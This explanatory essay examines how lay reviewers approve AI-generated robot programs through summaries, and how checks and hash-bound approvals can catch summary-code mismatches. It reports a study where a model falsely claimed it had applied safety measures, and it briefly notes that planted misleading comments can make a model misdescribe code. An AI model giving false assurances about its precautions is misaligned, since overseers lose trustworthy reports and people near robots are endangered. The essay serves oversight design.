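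The screen should show exact values even when the steps look right. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with AI agents for everyday tasks, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. Wrong parameter values were the main cause in 48.9% of these failures. But a bare number may mean little to a lay reader. Virk and Liu's participants struggled with an error measure of about 134 million because they had nothing to compare it with. "40 N" has the same problem. Comparing it with a 4 kg weight helps somewhat, but the force at which these vials break would be more useful.

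If a reviewer has seen an earlier version, the summary should list the changes first. Some IntelliExplain users overlooked small changes between explanations, and Yan and colleagues suggest highlighting them. A line such as "Grip on the glass: 40 N (was 4 N)" is much harder to miss than a new number in a familiar paragraph.

The wording of the question at the bottom of the screen also matters, because "Approve this program?" encourages reviewers to say yes. Asking them to describe the program in their own words is better in principle, but Virk and Liu's participants did that and still missed most of the flaws. In the second survey, their descriptions were more comprehensive but often mirrored the AI's outline, so they could easily omit anything the outline had left out.

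More specific questions could draw on what the reviewer knows about the work. Before showing the summary, the software could ask "How many times should the arm try to pick up a vial before it stops?" and "What should it do if someone walks up during a pick?" A technician who answers "three times" and then reads "There is no limit" has a clear reason to object. No one appears to have tested such questions with people who review robot programs, and reviewers would soon answer them out of habit if they were the same every day. Reviewers should also be able to answer "I don't know" and get help from an engineer, so that someone who can't judge whether 40 N will break the glass doesn't have to choose between approving and rejecting the program.

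## What happens when the summary and the code disagree

A reviewer can read a summary carefully, ask good questions, approve the program and still get a robot that does something different from what the summary describes. Some differences between the summary and the code exist before the review starts, while others appear weeks later, when someone edits the code or moves an object on the bench. The timing determines who could have noticed the difference.

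### Differences that exist before the approval

A summary built from the user's request or the model's plan matches the request even when the code does not. The reviewer has little chance of noticing the mismatch and ends up approving a restatement of the request without reviewing the program. If the summary mentions none of the choices the model made for the user, such as a 40 N grip force, it may not come from the code, though this is only a weak sign.

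A model that converts finished code into a view can also drop or change a step. If the error is visible at all, it appears as a box or sentence that changes when nobody asked for a change. Most such changes are harmless rewording, so readers soon learn to ignore them.

Converting code to a flowchart and back, as Cocobo does, can also change details that the flowchart omits, even in parts of the program the user didn't edit. Suppose Cocobo's model drew a flowchart of the vial program with a box reading "Pick up the vial" and no mention of force. If the user changed a different box and the model wrote new code from the chart alone, it would have to set the grip force again. The new force might be 40 N or 15 N, and the chart would look the same either way.

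Restricting each edit to part of the program reduces the risk that it will affect other parts. Ge and colleagues designed Cocobo to let users select boxes and request changes to only those. Only four of the 16 participants used this function, partly to make sure that a change applied to the right boxes, and the others did not find it especially useful. A reviewer who doesn't know about the risk has little reason to look for such a function.

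Someone can also plant misleading names or comments in code so that a model describes it falsely.

### Differences that appear later

An approved summary becomes outdated when someone edits the code without updating the summary. For example, an engineer might raise a speed to make up for a delay but leave the old speed in the summary. Unless the software shows which version of the code the summary describes, the next operator sees no sign of the change and relies on a description of the old program.

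Relying on people to remember to update the summary would be unwise. Ajaykumar and colleagues note that end users who are new to programming tend to prioritize efficiency and ease over maintainability and robustness. An engineer in a hurry may do the same.

In the opposite failure, a reviewer edits the summary but the change never reaches the code. In Cocobo, someone who edits the flowchart but forgets to press the "Sync Change" button could see the new step on the screen while the robot runs the old program. The model may also translate the edit incorrectly. The only sign may be that the robot behaves as before. This is arguably worse than an ordinary contradiction, because the reviewer has found a hazard and stopped worrying about it, believing it fixed.

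Other differences appear only at run time, when the program uses information that its text does not contain. The vial program's half-metre rule depends on a sensor that may not detect a person behind a cabinet. In the block system of Gargioni and Fogli, a user defines a location by moving the arm there and saving the position under a name, such as "box". As with gripping force, the block shows only the name. If someone later moves the box 20 cm to the left, the arm will release the highlighter over the desk. The block and the stored data still match, so the reviewer sees no sign of a problem until the robot moves.

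A robot's controller can supply missing values too. If a program gives no speed for a movement, the controller typically uses a default that an engineer set during installation.

### A correction that changes nothing

Suppose the reviewer approves the vial program after reading that the robot puts each vial in the rack, "slowing down when a person is near". A colleague later walks up while the arm is holding a vial. The program detects the colleague and sets the speed to 0.25 m/s, but the arm then places the vial at 0.8 m/s because the speed inside `place` takes priority. The arm travels half a metre in a little over 0.6 seconds instead of two seconds, which leaves the colleague far less time to step back.

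Nobody is hurt, and nobody measures the speed. The reviewer later learns that the slow speed is 0.25 m/s, decides that this is still too fast near people, and changes it to 0.1 m/s in the summary. The software updates the code correctly:

```
    if a person is within 0.5 m:
        set_speed(0.1 m/s)
    place(rack, speed=0.8 m/s)
```

The arm moves as it did before the correction. The reviewer's request, the summary and the code all contain 0.1 m/s, so comparing the three would make the edit look successful. But the arm's speed is now eight times what the reviewer expects, up from about three times. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a collision would involve 64 times the expected energy, up from about ten times. The reviewer may also stand closer to the robot, believing that it has slowed down.

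An engineer who knows the override rule might delete the speed from `place`, which would remove the original contradiction. But if `set_speed` stays in force until another line changes it, the arm would place vials at the controller's default speed until someone first comes near. That speed is a stored setting that the reviewer cannot see in the program. After that, the arm would place every vial at 0.1 m/s, even in an empty room, because no line restores the normal speed. Picking would still happen at 0.8 m/s.

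A better repair gives `place` an explicit speed in both cases, 0.1 m/s when a person is near and 0.8 m/s otherwise. The arm still wouldn't slow down for someone who arrives after the check, so the summary would have to mention that.

### Which version governs

A laboratory needs a rule for what happens when the summary and the code differ. It could treat the summary as advisory and have the robot run the code regardless. It could execute only the view that the reviewer approved. It could also block the program whenever the software detects a mismatch.

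The advisory rule is the most flexible. The model can write any program the robot supports, engineers can correct a fault at once, and a bad summary never stops production. The rule also describes what actually happens in any system where the code is separate from the summary. However, the reviewer cannot tell which sentences in the summary are true, so their approval gives little protection. The rule is reasonable when an engineer also reads the code, or when barriers and hardware limits keep the robot safe whatever the program contains, but it is hard to defend when a lay reviewer is the main safeguard.

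Running only the view that the reviewer approved, as Gargioni and Fogli do with their blocks, prevents a mismatch between view and code. But it limits users to the existing blocks, so a laboratory that wants its robot to weigh vials and reject light ones has to wait until an engineer adds a block for weighing. The approach also doesn't work for ordinary prose, because a robot cannot execute a paragraph. A model would have to turn the paragraph into code, which can introduce new errors.

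This rule does not guarantee that reviewers understand what they approve. If the robot ran the vial program's blocks directly, it would still place vials at 0.8 m/s, the speed set in the Place block.

Blocking a program when its summary contradicts the code lets the model write ordinary code while giving the summary some authority. It also causes delays and false alarms, and how many depends on the quality of the check. Suppose a laboratory submits 1,000 programs a year and 50 have summaries that contradict the code. A check that finds 90% of the contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of the other programs would block 45 programs with bad summaries and 95 with good ones. Only about a third of the blocks would be justified, and five contradictions would still get through. At 20 minutes per block, an engineer would spend nearly 47 hours a year on them. These numbers are invented, but the pattern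 is typical when real errors are uncommon. After a few months of mostly false alarms, people will want a way to override the block.

When a mismatch blocks a program, the reviewer cannot resolve it alone, because deciding whether the summary or the code is wrong requires reading the code. If the model can rewrite the summary until the check passes, and the check looks only for false statements, the model could pass by leaving out details. The blocking rule therefore has to treat missing safety-relevant facts as mismatches too, which will probably cause more false alarms.

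Refusing to start a program is usually safe, but stopping it halfway may leave a robot arm holding a glass vial over someone's hands. The check should therefore finish before the first movement, and engineers need to plan separately for problems that appear during the run.

| Source of the difference | Advisory summary | Only the approved view runs | Mismatch blocks the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary describes the intention | The robot follows the code | The robot follows the view, even if the view misstates the request | Blocked if the check finds the difference |
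| A model converts the code wrongly | The robot follows the code | Does not arise, because there is no separate code | Blocked if the check finds the difference |
| Someone edits the code later | The robot follows code that the reviewer never approved | Does not arise, because engineers edit the view itself | Blocked until there is a new summary and approval |
| An edit to the summary does not reach the code | The old behaviour continues | The edit takes effect | Blocked if the check includes the edited summary |
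| A sensor, stored setting or default supplies a value | Not prevented | Not prevented | Partly prevented, if the check includes stored settings |

None of the rules fully deals with the last row. For routine tasks with a lay reviewer, executing the approved view seems best because it depends least on a check that may fail. When a task needs code that the view cannot express, blocking is better than an advisory summary if an engineer is available to resolve the blocks. Either way, the laboratory has to control who can change stored settings.

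### What the reviewer has approved

Software usually stores an approval as permission for a particular program to run, but the reviewer has only agreed to a description of that program, like someone who signs a contract in a foreign language after reading a translation. The difference matters only when the description doesn't match the program, because then a program that the reviewer might have rejected has permission to run.

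When a summary states a fact clearly, a reviewer who approves the summary accepts that fact. A reviewer who reads "Grip on the glass: 40 N" and approves has accepted 40 N, though perhaps without knowing whether the glass can withstand it.

The case is less clear when the summary omits a fact. Nobody expects a reviewer to approve every joint angle, and a reviewer who accepts a short summary leaves such details to the people who built the system. It is reasonable to infer that the reviewer trusts the omitted values to be ordinary, but not that the reviewer has agreed to any grip force, including one that breaks the vial.

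When the code contradicts the summary, the reviewer's approval does not cover what the code does. For example, a reviewer may approve a program partly because the summary says the robot slows down when a person is near. If the code does not slow the robot, the approval cannot justify running the program, because it lacks a safeguard the reviewer relied on.

A reviewer's approval does not cover later changes to the program, however small, unless the reviewer agreed in advance to that kind of change. A laboratory could, for instance, let engineers reduce speeds without another review but require one for any increase. Even speed reductions need care, because slowing one movement can change when the arm reaches a shared area.

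### What the record should contain

A log entry with a name, a time and the word "approved" would be almost useless after an accident. For the vial program after the reviewer's correction, a constructed record might look like this:

```
REQUEST          Put the vials in the rack. Slow down when someone is close.
SUMMARY SHOWN    Full text and layout, saved as displayed
PANELS OPENED    None
SUMMARY MADE BY  Model and version, instructions, information supplied
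CODE             Version 3, with fingerprint
LIBRARY          Version 12, with fingerprint
STORED SETTINGS  Copy taken at approval
REVIEWER'S EDIT  Slow speed: 0.25 m/s changed to 0.1 m/s
CODE CHANGE      set_speed(0.25 m/s) changed to set_speed(0.1 m/s)
SPEED WHEN PLACING, PERSON NEAR   0.8 m/s before, 0.8 m/s after
```

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. In practice it changes whenever any character in the file changes, so the software can tell whether the program about to run is the one the record describes. The library needs its own fingerprint because an engineer could change the override rule without editing the vial program. The copy of the stored settings makes it possible to detect changes to gripping forces, positions and defaults.

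The record needs to include the summary's exact text and layout because a language model may not produce the same summary again, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. The note about panels shows whether the reviewer saw a value or only could have seen it.

The last line is the most useful because it shows that the correction had no effect. To fill it in, someone would have to measure or simulate the speed when a person is nearby, which takes extra time. Without it, every other entry suggests that the reviewer's edit worked.

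Keeping such records would also make accidents of this kind easier to recognize. If an investigator has only the code and the robot's movements, an arm that moved too fast looks like a simple programming error. Only the summary shows that someone had considered the hazard and believed the program dealt with it.

### European rules on information and oversight

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period in which both apply, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation's general safety requirements call for control information that is unambiguous, easy to understand and not so extensive that it overloads the operator. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also communicate its planned actions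 comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". This comes closest to requiring a program summary, although a fixed vial program may not count as self-evolving. Manufacturers must prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard, and machines must collect evidence of changes to their software. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the requirements for software evidence and version logs, arguing that these requirements are unclear and lack harmonised standards. The regulation does not cover machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so some experimental robots are exempt.

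Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category, but Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover only high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself a machine. A model that writes robot programs may not qualify, because the 2026 regulation does not treat AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience as having a safety function, though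 the model could still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people. Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements mention summaries of generated code.

### Who answers for an error the reviewer could not see

A laboratory needs its own division of responsibility before the robot starts, separate from the liability law that will decide who pays after an accident. A sensible principle is that people are responsible for what they could see, understand and change. For example, a reviewer makes a mistake by approving a summary that lists a grip force of 40 N and notes that the vials break at 30 N, but not by approving one that omits the grip force.

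The engineers who design the summary are better placed to deal with omissions, since they decide what information the model receives and which facts every summary must contain. Whoever maintains the function library should make sure rules such as the speed override reach the software that writes the summaries. An engineer who edits an approved program is responsible for getting it approved again. The laboratory's managers decide which version governs, whether reviewers have enough time, and whether an engineer is available to help.

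Suppliers may try to shift this responsibility with a notice such as "Summaries may contain errors. Check before running." The advice might help a programmer, who can open the code, but reviewers who cannot read code cannot follow it, so the notice should not make them responsible for a contradiction.

It is fair to object that reviewers will become careless if they rarely have to answer for an accident, because an approval that commits them to nothing is only a formality. But holding them responsible for errors they cannot see would not make them check the visible ones more carefully. It would more likely lead them to reject everything unfamiliar, or to approve everything and hope that nothing happens.

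Responsibility is harder to assign when a value is in a closed settings panel. The reviewer could have opened the Place block and found 0.8 m/s, but would also have needed to know the override rule to recognize the error. Most of the responsibility belongs to whoever put the speed in a closed panel and left the rule out of the summary. If the summary had stated "The arm places vials at 0.8 m/s even when a person is near", the reviewer would share responsibility for approving the program.

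## Checking a summary against the code before approval

The engineers who design a summary can remove many of its errors before a reviewer reads it. Most safety-relevant facts are in the code or follow from it by fixed rules, so ordinary software can extract them, which leaves a language model much less opportunity to get them wrong. The procedure below combines existing techniques, but no published study appears to have tested all of it on robot programs.

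1. Parse the code into a syntax tree.
2. List every number in a motion call, a gripping call or a condition, with its unit.
3. Flag every loop without a limit and every input that may be empty.
4. Trace whether anything later overrides each setting, and when each safety check happens.
5. Fill in a fixed table from the results.
6. Let a language model write prose around the table, but not change the table.

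### Extracting the facts from the vial program

Parsing the vial program gives roughly this tree, with bare numbers as in a real program:

```
vials = detect "glass vial"
FOR each vial in vials
    WHILE not holding
        CALL pick         force = 40   speed = 0.8
    IF distance to person < 0.5
        CALL set_speed    0.25
    CALL place            speed = 0.8
```

The tree looks much like the program, but software can search it by type of element, for example to find every call that moves the arm. Parsing doesn't run the program, so the robot stays still.

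Other systems already check generated code this way. *STELP* (2026) parses model-written Python before running it, and lists an infinite loop in a flight-booking program as an example of a risk. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 checks to the syntax trees of generated control code, including two for unsafe divisions. One of its security checks raised false warnings because it did not recognize names defined inside nested functions, so engineers have to test the checks as well as the programs.

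A language model could also list the facts, but it is poorly suited to the task. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) found that code models were good at writing code but generally bad at producing syntax trees and tracing data through a program. Newer models have probably improved, but a parser still produces an exact syntax tree.

The numbers in the tree have no units, so the function library has to declare that `force` is in newtons and `speed` in metres per second. A wrong declaration would put the wrong unit into every summary. *Software Quality Assessment for Robot Operating System* (2020) lists two tools, PhrikyUnits and Phys, that check robot code for inconsistent physical units without running it. If the code contained `force=grip` instead of a number, the software would have to trace where `grip` got its value. If the value came from a sensor, the table could only show that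 the robot sets it during the run.

Missing precautions are harder to extract than numbers. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on security flaws in generated code, notes that rule-based tools are good at finding dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. In the vial program, two missing checks do leave patterns: a `while` loop with no counter or timeout, and a `for` loop over a detector's results with no test for an empty result. Engineers can write rules for both because they know a pick may fail and `detect` may find nothing. But they can't write a rule for a precaution nobody thought of, such as checking whether the rack slot is free.

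The loop rule will sometimes be wrong, because it is mathematically impossible for software to decide, for every program, whether its loops end. The rule can only report that it found no limit, which would be a false alarm if `pick` itself raised an error after ten failures.

To find the override, the software starts at `set_speed` and follows every path through the program, listing any movements that use the new setting. The path reaches `place` and then, on the next pass through the `for` loop, `pick`. Both have their own speeds, so the table can list the setting as having no effect. Compilers do much the same to find values that a program calculates and never uses. The trace works only if the library declares the override rule in a form that software can read, rather than only in a sentence in the documentation.

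To verify the timing of the person check, a reviewer similarly traces the last check before each movement. The program runs the check immediately before `place`, but it does not run it at any point before the first pick or between repeated attempts at a pick.

| Safety-relevant fact | How software finds it | What stays hidden inside the skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The arm picks at 0.8 m/s | Parsing: read the value in `pick` | Whether the controller caps the speed |
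| 2. The grip force is 40 N | Parsing: read the value in `pick` | Whether the fingers close gradually or hit the glass |
| 3. The arm retries without limit | Parsing: find a `while` loop with no counter or timeout | Whether `pick` gives up by itself |
| 4. A person counts as near at 0.5 m | Parsing: read the value in the condition | Where the sensor can't detect anyone |
| 5. The program checks for a person once per vial, after the pick | Tracing the order of checks and movements | Whether `pick` and `place` also watch for people |
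| 6. The arm places at 0.8 m/s even with a person near | Tracing the speed setting | The override rule, unless the library declares it |
| 7. If there are no vials, the program ends without a message | Tracing the path for an empty list | Whether `detect` reports an empty bench |

Simple parsing finds the first four facts, and tracing finds the other three. The right-hand column lists questions for whoever maintains the skills. An engineer can answer them once for the whole library, and the software can then add the answers to every summary.

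The reviewer's table should have the same rows for every program, including one for a retry limit and one for behaviour near people. If a program has no retry limit, the entry in that row is "none found", which is easier to notice than a sentence missing from a prose summary.

### Prose around a fixed table

Seven rows of values don't explain what the program is for, so a short paragraph of prose is still useful. But the model may copy a number wrongly or attach it to the wrong action. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to avoid most copying errors, in which the model writes a placeholder wherever it would otherwise copy a value from the data. For the vial program, the model might write "The gripper holds each vial with {{pick.force}}", and ordinary software would then insert "40 N".

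Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of basketball games, which contain many similar numbers. With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the placeholders referred to the right entry in more than 99.5% of cases. A simpler method, which searched the finished text for each value and matched it to a likely source, was right less than half the time. The vial program would cause the same difficulty because 0.8 m/s occurs twice, so a search for "0.8" wouldn't show whether the value came from picking or placing.

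In a second experiment, 60 people looked for planted errors in these summaries. They were about 20% faster when they could hover over a number to see its source, but they found no more errors. It therefore seems better to prevent wrong numbers than to rely on readers to trace them.

Placeholders also don't ensure that the words around the numbers are correct. "The arm slows to {{set_speed.value}} when a person is near" would produce the correct value in a false sentence. A laboratory could forbid the model to describe speeds, forces and conditions in prose, so that it could describe only the purpose and order of the steps. Anything else in the prose has to be checked.

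### Checking the prose claim by claim

ReFEree, the scoring method of Bae and colleagues, first splits the summary into sentences with a standard language tool. Ordinary software then parses every file in the project and builds a graph that links each function, class and variable to the others it uses. The software collects the definitions one link away from the code under review and stops there because earlier research found that more distant code adds noise. It also looks up the documentation for functions outside the project.

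A language model then checks each sentence for the four kinds of error, using the code and the collected definitions. In one example, a function converts the host name in a web address and returns the complete address, but according to the summary it returns a list of parts. BERTScore, which measures similarity in wording, gave this summary 0.81 out of 1. People rated it 0.60, and ReFEree gave it 0.55.

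The vial program's false sentence about slowing down would be a good test of the search for related code. If the documentation of `place` contains the override rule, the model receives the rule and can reject the sentence. If the rule is in the documentation of a lower-level function that `place` calls, the rule is two links away, and the false sentence would probably pass.

Bae and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions. They had ChatGPT write summaries that each contained at least one deliberately false sentence. They used three models to draft labels for every sentence, and three people with programming experience corrected the labels.

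| Result on the benchmark | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of ReFEree's score with human ratings | 0.459 | 0.480 |
| The same, without the related code | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| Average correlation for the best rival method | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| Accuracy of single verdicts on sentences | 93.4% | 93.0% |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the overall score follows human judgement only moderately well. The verdicts on single sentences are more useful for approval because they show an engineer where to look. But a four-sentence summary needs 16 verdicts. If each has an independent 93% chance of being right, all 16 will be right only about a third of the time. In a laboratory that blocks programs when a verdict reports a mismatch, many of the wrong verdicts would cause false alarms.

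The results also depend on the model. These came from GPT-4.1-mini, which cost about $0.004 per summary. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the correlation for Python was only 0.187. A stronger model from 2026 may well do better than either.

Bae and colleagues state that ReFEree does not assess completeness, so a true summary can pass even if it covers none of the code. The extracted table makes up for much of this, because software can also check the table against the summary. For each row, a model labels whether the summary agrees with it, contradicts it or leaves it out. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a similar two-way comparison when translating sentences about code into formal conditions, checking clause by clause that each version covers the other.

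### Regenerating the code from the summary

Another way to look for omissions is to give the summary to a second model, have it write a new program, and compare that program with the original. *Clover* (2023), a system for generating programs with formal proofs, relies on the same idea, that a model should be able to reconstruct code from its annotations alone if they describe it completely. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) uses the idea to measure a model's ability, with tests that compare how the two programs behave.

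Suppose the summary is "The robot picks up each vial and places it in the rack." The second model has to choose a grip force because the summary doesn't give one. If it chooses 15 N and the original program uses 40 N, the difference shows that the summary left out the grip force.

Regenerated programs differ from the original for many other reasons. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) use these differences to create faulty programs on purpose, which help them choose software tests. GPT-4o-mini described 40 Python methods from real projects, then wrote ten new versions of each from its own descriptions. The figures below cover versions whose text differed from the original.

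| Outcome for the new version | Precise description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Ran, but behaved differently in the tests | 65.5% | 70.75% |
| Failed with an error | 32.75% | 28.74% |
| No difference in the tests | 2% | 0.25% |

In one case, the original code added a space before a comment unless the comment began with certain punctuation marks. The description was nearly right but left out which marks, and the new version checked for different ones. Hamidi and colleagues used a small model and methods that depended on code the model could not see, so a stronger model with the full library would probably do much better.

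Comparing a program with one regenerated from its summary can miss a small change, because the two programs would have differed anyway. If someone raises the grip force from 4 N to 40 N and the summary omits it, that difference can be lost among the others. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib and colleagues considered regeneration and decided against it for this reason.

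A match can also mislead. The second model may fill a gap in the summary with the usual choice, and if the first model made the same choice, the programs will agree on a detail the summary never mentioned. This could happen with an endless `while not holding` loop, which is a common pattern. *Clover* requires only one match in three attempts when it reconstructs a description from annotations. For a robot, it would be safer to regenerate the program several times and check how much the results vary. Grip forces of 10, 15 and 40 N from the same summary would strongly suggest that the summary doesn't state the force.

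Extracting the fact table from each regenerated program and comparing only the tables would remove some of the noise by eliminating differences in variable names and layout. But regeneration is better as an extra test than as the main one. *claimcheck* (2026) cites an experiment on mathematical statements in which the round trip scored 0.65 and the competing method 0.85 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

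### Mutation as an acceptance test

Those checks apply to one summary at a time. Before a laboratory uses a summarizer, it can measure how often the summarizer misses a change. Here, "summarizer" means the model together with its instructions, the library documentation and the extraction rules.

An engineer takes programs like the ones the laboratory will use and makes one mutation in each. Useful mutations for a vial robot include raising the grip force, deleting the person check, moving that check to after `place`, or removing a retry limit. The summarizer describes each mutated program in a fresh session. A person who has only that summary then answers a question about the changed fact, such as "How many times will the arm try?" A wrong answer or "I can't tell" counts as a miss.

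This is stricter than the side-by-side comparison by Khatib and colleagues. In their study, two judges working independently agreed on 96.6% of 324 cases, which suggests that people can score such tests consistently.

Some mutations, such as lowering `set_speed` from 0.25 to 0.1 m/s in the vial program, change the code without changing what the robot does. They don't belong in the count of misses, but they make a good separate test. After this speed change, the summary should still state that the arm places vials at 0.8 m/s.

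Suppose the summarizer passes every trial. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 trials with no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 with no misses, the upper bound is about 1%. One miss in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

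Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Trying 300 different grip forces in the same program tests almost the same thing 300 times. If an engineer makes ten mutations in each of 30 programs, and the summarizer tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 300. The bound also depends on the types of mutation tested. A test with 100 changed values, 100 changed conditions and 100 deleted or moved lines supports a bound of about 1% for that mixture, but only about 3% for deleted or moved lines alone. GPT-5.2 missed deleted or moved lines the most.

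The bound holds only for programs like those tested. A test on three hundred pick-and-place programs provides no evidence about a robot that pours liquids, or about programs ten times as long. A new model version or a change to the instructions requires a new test. If engineers change the instructions after a failure, the new test also needs new mutations, because the change may have fixed only the cases they had already seen.

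Requiring no misses in 300 trials is demanding, since a summarizer that misses one change in a thousand would still fail about a quarter of such tests. Laboratories could share the work by testing a common library. They could also borrow mutations from robotics, where *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) applies the technique to robot software.

### Checks on the movement itself

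A summary can match the code perfectly and still leave out that the arm's elbow passes within a centimetre of a shelf. Someone has to run the program, at least in simulation, to discover this.

In *RoboCritics*, Kim and colleagues run a generated program in simulation and record a trace, which contains the arm's position at each moment, the distances between its parts and the time. Five fixed checks, called critics, then examine the trace:

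- The speed check measures how far each part of the arm moves between two moments and divides by the time. A part that moves 6 cm in 0.05 seconds has a speed of 1.2 m/s.
- The collision check measures the gap between the gripper and each object.
- The pose check looks for "spearing", in which the gripper moves fast in the direction its fingers point.
- The pinch check looks for parts of the arm that come close enough together to trap a hand.
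- The space check compares the volume the arm sweeps through with the permitted workspace.

Each check returns OK, a warning or an error, with a plain explanation. The user can press a button to send a warning to the language model, which then revises the program.

Kim and colleagues first compared this arrangement with putting the same rules in the model's instructions. On three tasks, programs averaged 7.7 out of 10 with the external checks and 6.3 with the instructions alone. With instructions alone, the model often produced false statements that it had followed the rules. In one case it wrote "Speed was reduced using lib.reduce_speed(25) to enhance safety." The command was correct, but programs with such assurances still moved the robot unsafely. This is the clearest evidence from a robot system that a model's account of its own precautions needs an outside check.

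In the study with 18 people, the half who had the checks produced higher-scoring programs on all three tasks:

| Task | With checks | Without checks | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | No (p = 0.026) |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | No (p = 0.027) |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | Possibly (p = 0.221) |

The same five checks produced both the warnings and the scores, so the results show that people can use the warnings to satisfy the checks, but they don't show that the robots were safer. Kim and colleagues did not compare the checks with the judgement of robotics experts. The automatic repairs often failed to remove pinch points, and one participant admitted to pressing the repair button without studying what it changed.

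The vial program would probably pass the speed check, because the arm moves at 0.8 m/s and the recommended limit in one of RoboCritics' warnings is 1 m/s. The danger comes from moving at that speed near a person. The laboratory would therefore need an extra check with a lower speed limit for whenever someone is close, and a simulation that includes a person.

A program with conditions needs more than one simulated run. Hu and colleagues test generated programs from several starting situations. Their simulator leaves out physics and records only which skills the program calls and in what order, so each run is quick. They then check the order against fixed rules. For example, a program that counts conference rooms without markers fails if it reports a number before visiting every room, even if the number is correct. For the vial program, the starting situations could include an empty bench,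 a vial that always slips, and a colleague who walks up during a pick.

A laboratory without a simulator might use a language model instead. Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, had a model read drone programs and describe the flight step by step. The descriptions matched two standard drone simulators in over 97.5% of cases, although this test used programs known to be correct. On one flight controller, 85% to 90% of tasks succeeded when a second model used the descriptions to find and correct errors in generated code, compared with 33% to 43% when a model judged the code directly. The model still has to be given the library's rules, and a drone flying a pattern is simpler than an arm that reacts to people.

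Findings from a run should stand beside the summary with the situation in which they occurred. Otherwise a reviewer may read a safe result from one run as a general promise. In this constructed example, the figures under "In simulation" are invented:

```
FROM THE CODE
  Speed when placing, person near:      0.8 m/s

IN SIMULATION  (3 vials, one person standing 0.4 m away)
  Fastest part of the arm:              0.8 m/s    TOO FAST NEAR A PERSON
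  Smallest gap to an object:            1 cm       WARNING

NOT SIMULATED
  Empty bench. Slipping vial. Person arriving during a pick.
```

The software should print these results without letting a model reword them. The reviewer can then use the simulated speed to catch a false statement in the summary that the arm slows down, even if the extraction rules missed the override.

### Binding the approval to one version

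These checks lose their value if someone changes the program afterwards. The approval record should therefore tie the approval to the program file's cryptographic hash, which serves as its fingerprint. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

When the reviewer approves, the software calculates a hash over everything that determines the robot's behaviour: the program, the function library, the stored settings and any neural networks that the skills use. The hash also covers the summary, so that nobody can later swap in a better one. The approval contains this hash and the reviewer's digital signature. Before each run, the robot's controller recalculates the hash and does not start the program if it differs. Any change to these items therefore voids the approval, even one that the person who made it considered harmless.

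*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a similar design for AI agents. Software outside the agent's control produces the approval screen from the exact action, the approver's phone signs the hash of that action, and only the stored copy of the action can run. Robots should also run only the stored copy, because otherwise someone could replace the file after the check but before the robot first moves. The design rules out systems such as VeBot, which let a model rewrite parts of the program during the run, unless each rewrite goes back to the reviewer.

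A strict hash also changes for reasons that don't matter, such as the software saving the same settings in a different order, and the reviewer then has to approve the program again. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), which binds permissions to an agent's plan, therefore assumes a canonical encoding, which is one fixed way of writing the same content. The laboratory could go further and hash the syntax tree, so that adding a blank line doesn't change the hash.

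The same paper treats binding an approval to a program as separate from preventing its reuse. A hash prevents an approval for one program from authorizing another, but it doesn't stop someone from using a valid approval again a year later, after the laboratory has switched to thinner vials. The controller can keep a list of approvals it has already used, or each approval can have an expiry date.

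*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes hashes as evidence that a record existed and that nobody has altered it. A hash of the vial program and its false summary would be just as valid as a hash of the program and a true summary. The software should therefore create the approval request only after the other checks have finished, and include their results in the hash.
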